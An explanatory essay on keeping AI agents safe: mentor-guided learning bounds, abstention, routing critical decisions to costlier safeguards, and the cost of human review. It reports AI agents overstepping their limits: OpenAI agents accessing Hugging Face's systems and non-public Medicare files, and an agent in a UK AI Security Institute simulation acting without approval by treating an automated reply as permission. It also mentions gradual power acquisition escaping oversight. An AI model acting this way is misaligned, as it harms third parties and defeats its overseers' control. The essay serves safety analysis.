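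$$\big|\mu_t(s, \pi(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is another situation, $\pi$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar cancer risks if they are otherwise alike.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption isn't enough by itself. In a numerical version of their construction, all situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but learning which one reveals nothing about the other sections. With $L = 1$, the wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it will choose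 wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated (both are standard measures of complexity). The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those whose choices differ from the mentor's. Before it takes an action that a candidate policy selects, it checks whether the mentor chose that action in an earlier situation within distance $r$ of the current one. If not, the agent asks for help.

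The weighting limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk from each one to $Lr$. Plaut and colleagues choose $r$ so that the agent's total added risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both approach zero as the planned number of decisions grows.

How much safety the guarantee provides depends on the mentor. An agent that imitates a reckless mentor will be nearly as dangerous as the mentor, so Plaut and colleagues suggest perhaps avoiding applications where no mentor is almost entirely safe.

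*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that must also do useful work. It proves that an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's even when some errors are permanent and nobody can reset the environment. The number of questions grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and the other factors in the bound, an agent that makes a million decisions would ask about 3% of the time if $n = 1$, 53% of the time if $n = 10$ and 93% of the time if $n = 100$. With ten dimensions, it would need about $10^{44}$ decisions before the share fell to 1%.

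This is an upper bound, so a real agent might ask less often, and an initial set of examples could considerably reduce the number of questions. But the paper says the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One obstacle is that the agent must measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing method can do.

A mentor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* points out that giving every AI system a human supervisor may be impractical as the number of systems grows. It studies an agent that can act or abstain, where abstaining always earns zero. The agent acts only when the situation is close enough to familiar ones and it has no evidence that acting is harmful.

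Caution has limits here too. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent can't safely learn where acting would help, so the best it can do is always abstain. When it abstains, it also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. The theory assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true for an agent drafting an email but not for a self-driving car in fast traffic.

### Concentrating the spending on critical decisions

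Developers often object that they can't afford expensive safeguards, because competitors without them would charge less. One proposal is to use such safeguards only for critical decisions. If a share $f$ of decisions gets treatment that costs $m$ times as much, the average cost rises by a factor of

$$1 + f(m - 1)$$

Spending 100 times the usual amount on one decision in 1,000 would raise a developer's total cost by about 10%, whereas spending that much on every decision would multiply the total by 100. The extra money could pay for a more thoroughly tested model, several independent checks or approval by an expert.

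This works only if somebody can tell which decisions are critical. Suppose the ordinary agent fails on one critical decision in 1,000 and the expensive one on one in a million. If the company mistakenly leaves 1% of critical decisions to the ordinary agent, the overall failure rate is

$$0.01 \times 10^{-3} + 0.99 \times 10^{-6} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is still about 90 times better than using the ordinary agent for everything, but 11 times worse than using the expensive agent for every critical decision. Making the expensive agent perfect would barely help, because almost all the remaining failures come from critical decisions mistakenly sent to the ordinary agent.

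Companies can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance where critical actions may happen. Many businesses give only a few trusted employees access to the bank account, and everyone else has to ask them to make payments. An agent without the account's password can't make a large transfer, even if nobody has classified the transfer as critical.

Neither approach works as well for harm that builds up gradually. The specification in *SIGMA* warns that each acquisition of resources or power may not look dangerous on its own, although together they can escape oversight. A company that judges each one separately would send them all to the cheap agent.

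### Two incidents in 2026

Whether current deployments are low-stakes depends on how much harm agents can do and how soon people find out. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents provide some evidence on both.

The first is the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) dates it to 9–13 July and reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

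The second involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. OpenAI learned of this in August, through a review of its models' behaviour that followed the Hugging Face attack.

Defenders of the low-stakes view can reply that people contained both incidents and learned from them. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The government ordered an urgent review of how it handles such incidents, and a minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a technical report and asked METR and Redwood Research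 for an outside analysis, which covered 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). One lesson OpenAI lists is that security controls must be independent of one another.

This reply is right about the outcomes, but whether the stakes are low depends on the worst a decision could have done. The Medicare incident was mild largely because the portal held aggregate statistics. An agent that behaved the same way, with the same delay, but reached patient records could have seriously and permanently harmed people's privacy.

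The delays are the stronger evidence against calling these deployments low-stakes. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to connect the attack to its own agents, and at least six weeks to discover the Medicare access. In six weeks, a service that makes 100,000 decisions a day would make more than four million. A recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days would by then have permanently removed the earliest ones.

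OpenAI also found the earlier incident only after the later, larger one prompted a search, so the six weeks might easily have been longer. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack, and a target with weaker defences might not have noticed it.

Staged release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI attributes it mainly to a research model that it used only internally. The number of customers with access to a model is a poor measure of the stakes if the model can reach other people's systems during testing.

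Many everyday uses, such as drafting text that a person reads before sending, are still low-stakes. The two incidents show that agents with internet access can be high-stakes even when their assigned task is harmless. Limiting what such agents can reach would lower $\rho$, and monitoring them more closely would shorten the delay, but both have to work during development as well as after release.

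### The cost in speed

The main objection to these measures is that they slow everything down. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs a minute to check each one, the company must employ 17 reviewers for a single agent. It might be cheaper to have people do the work themselves.

Reviewing only the irreversible actions takes much less time than reviewing every action. If they make up 1% of the total, checking them takes ten minutes of each hour. But the agent may have to wait for an answer. If a task includes ten approvals and each takes half an hour to arrive, the task takes five hours longer. Review can't prevent a mistake if the agent acts without waiting for approval, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation when it treated an automated reply as permission.

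For some work, waiting is dangerous. An agent that defends a network may have to block an attacker within seconds, and an approval that arrives half an hour later is useless. The company can let such an agent act at once but restrict it to reversible actions, such as disconnecting a computer rather than erasing it. If only an irreversible action would be fast enough, the company can no longer lower the stakes and has to depend on the agent's reliability.
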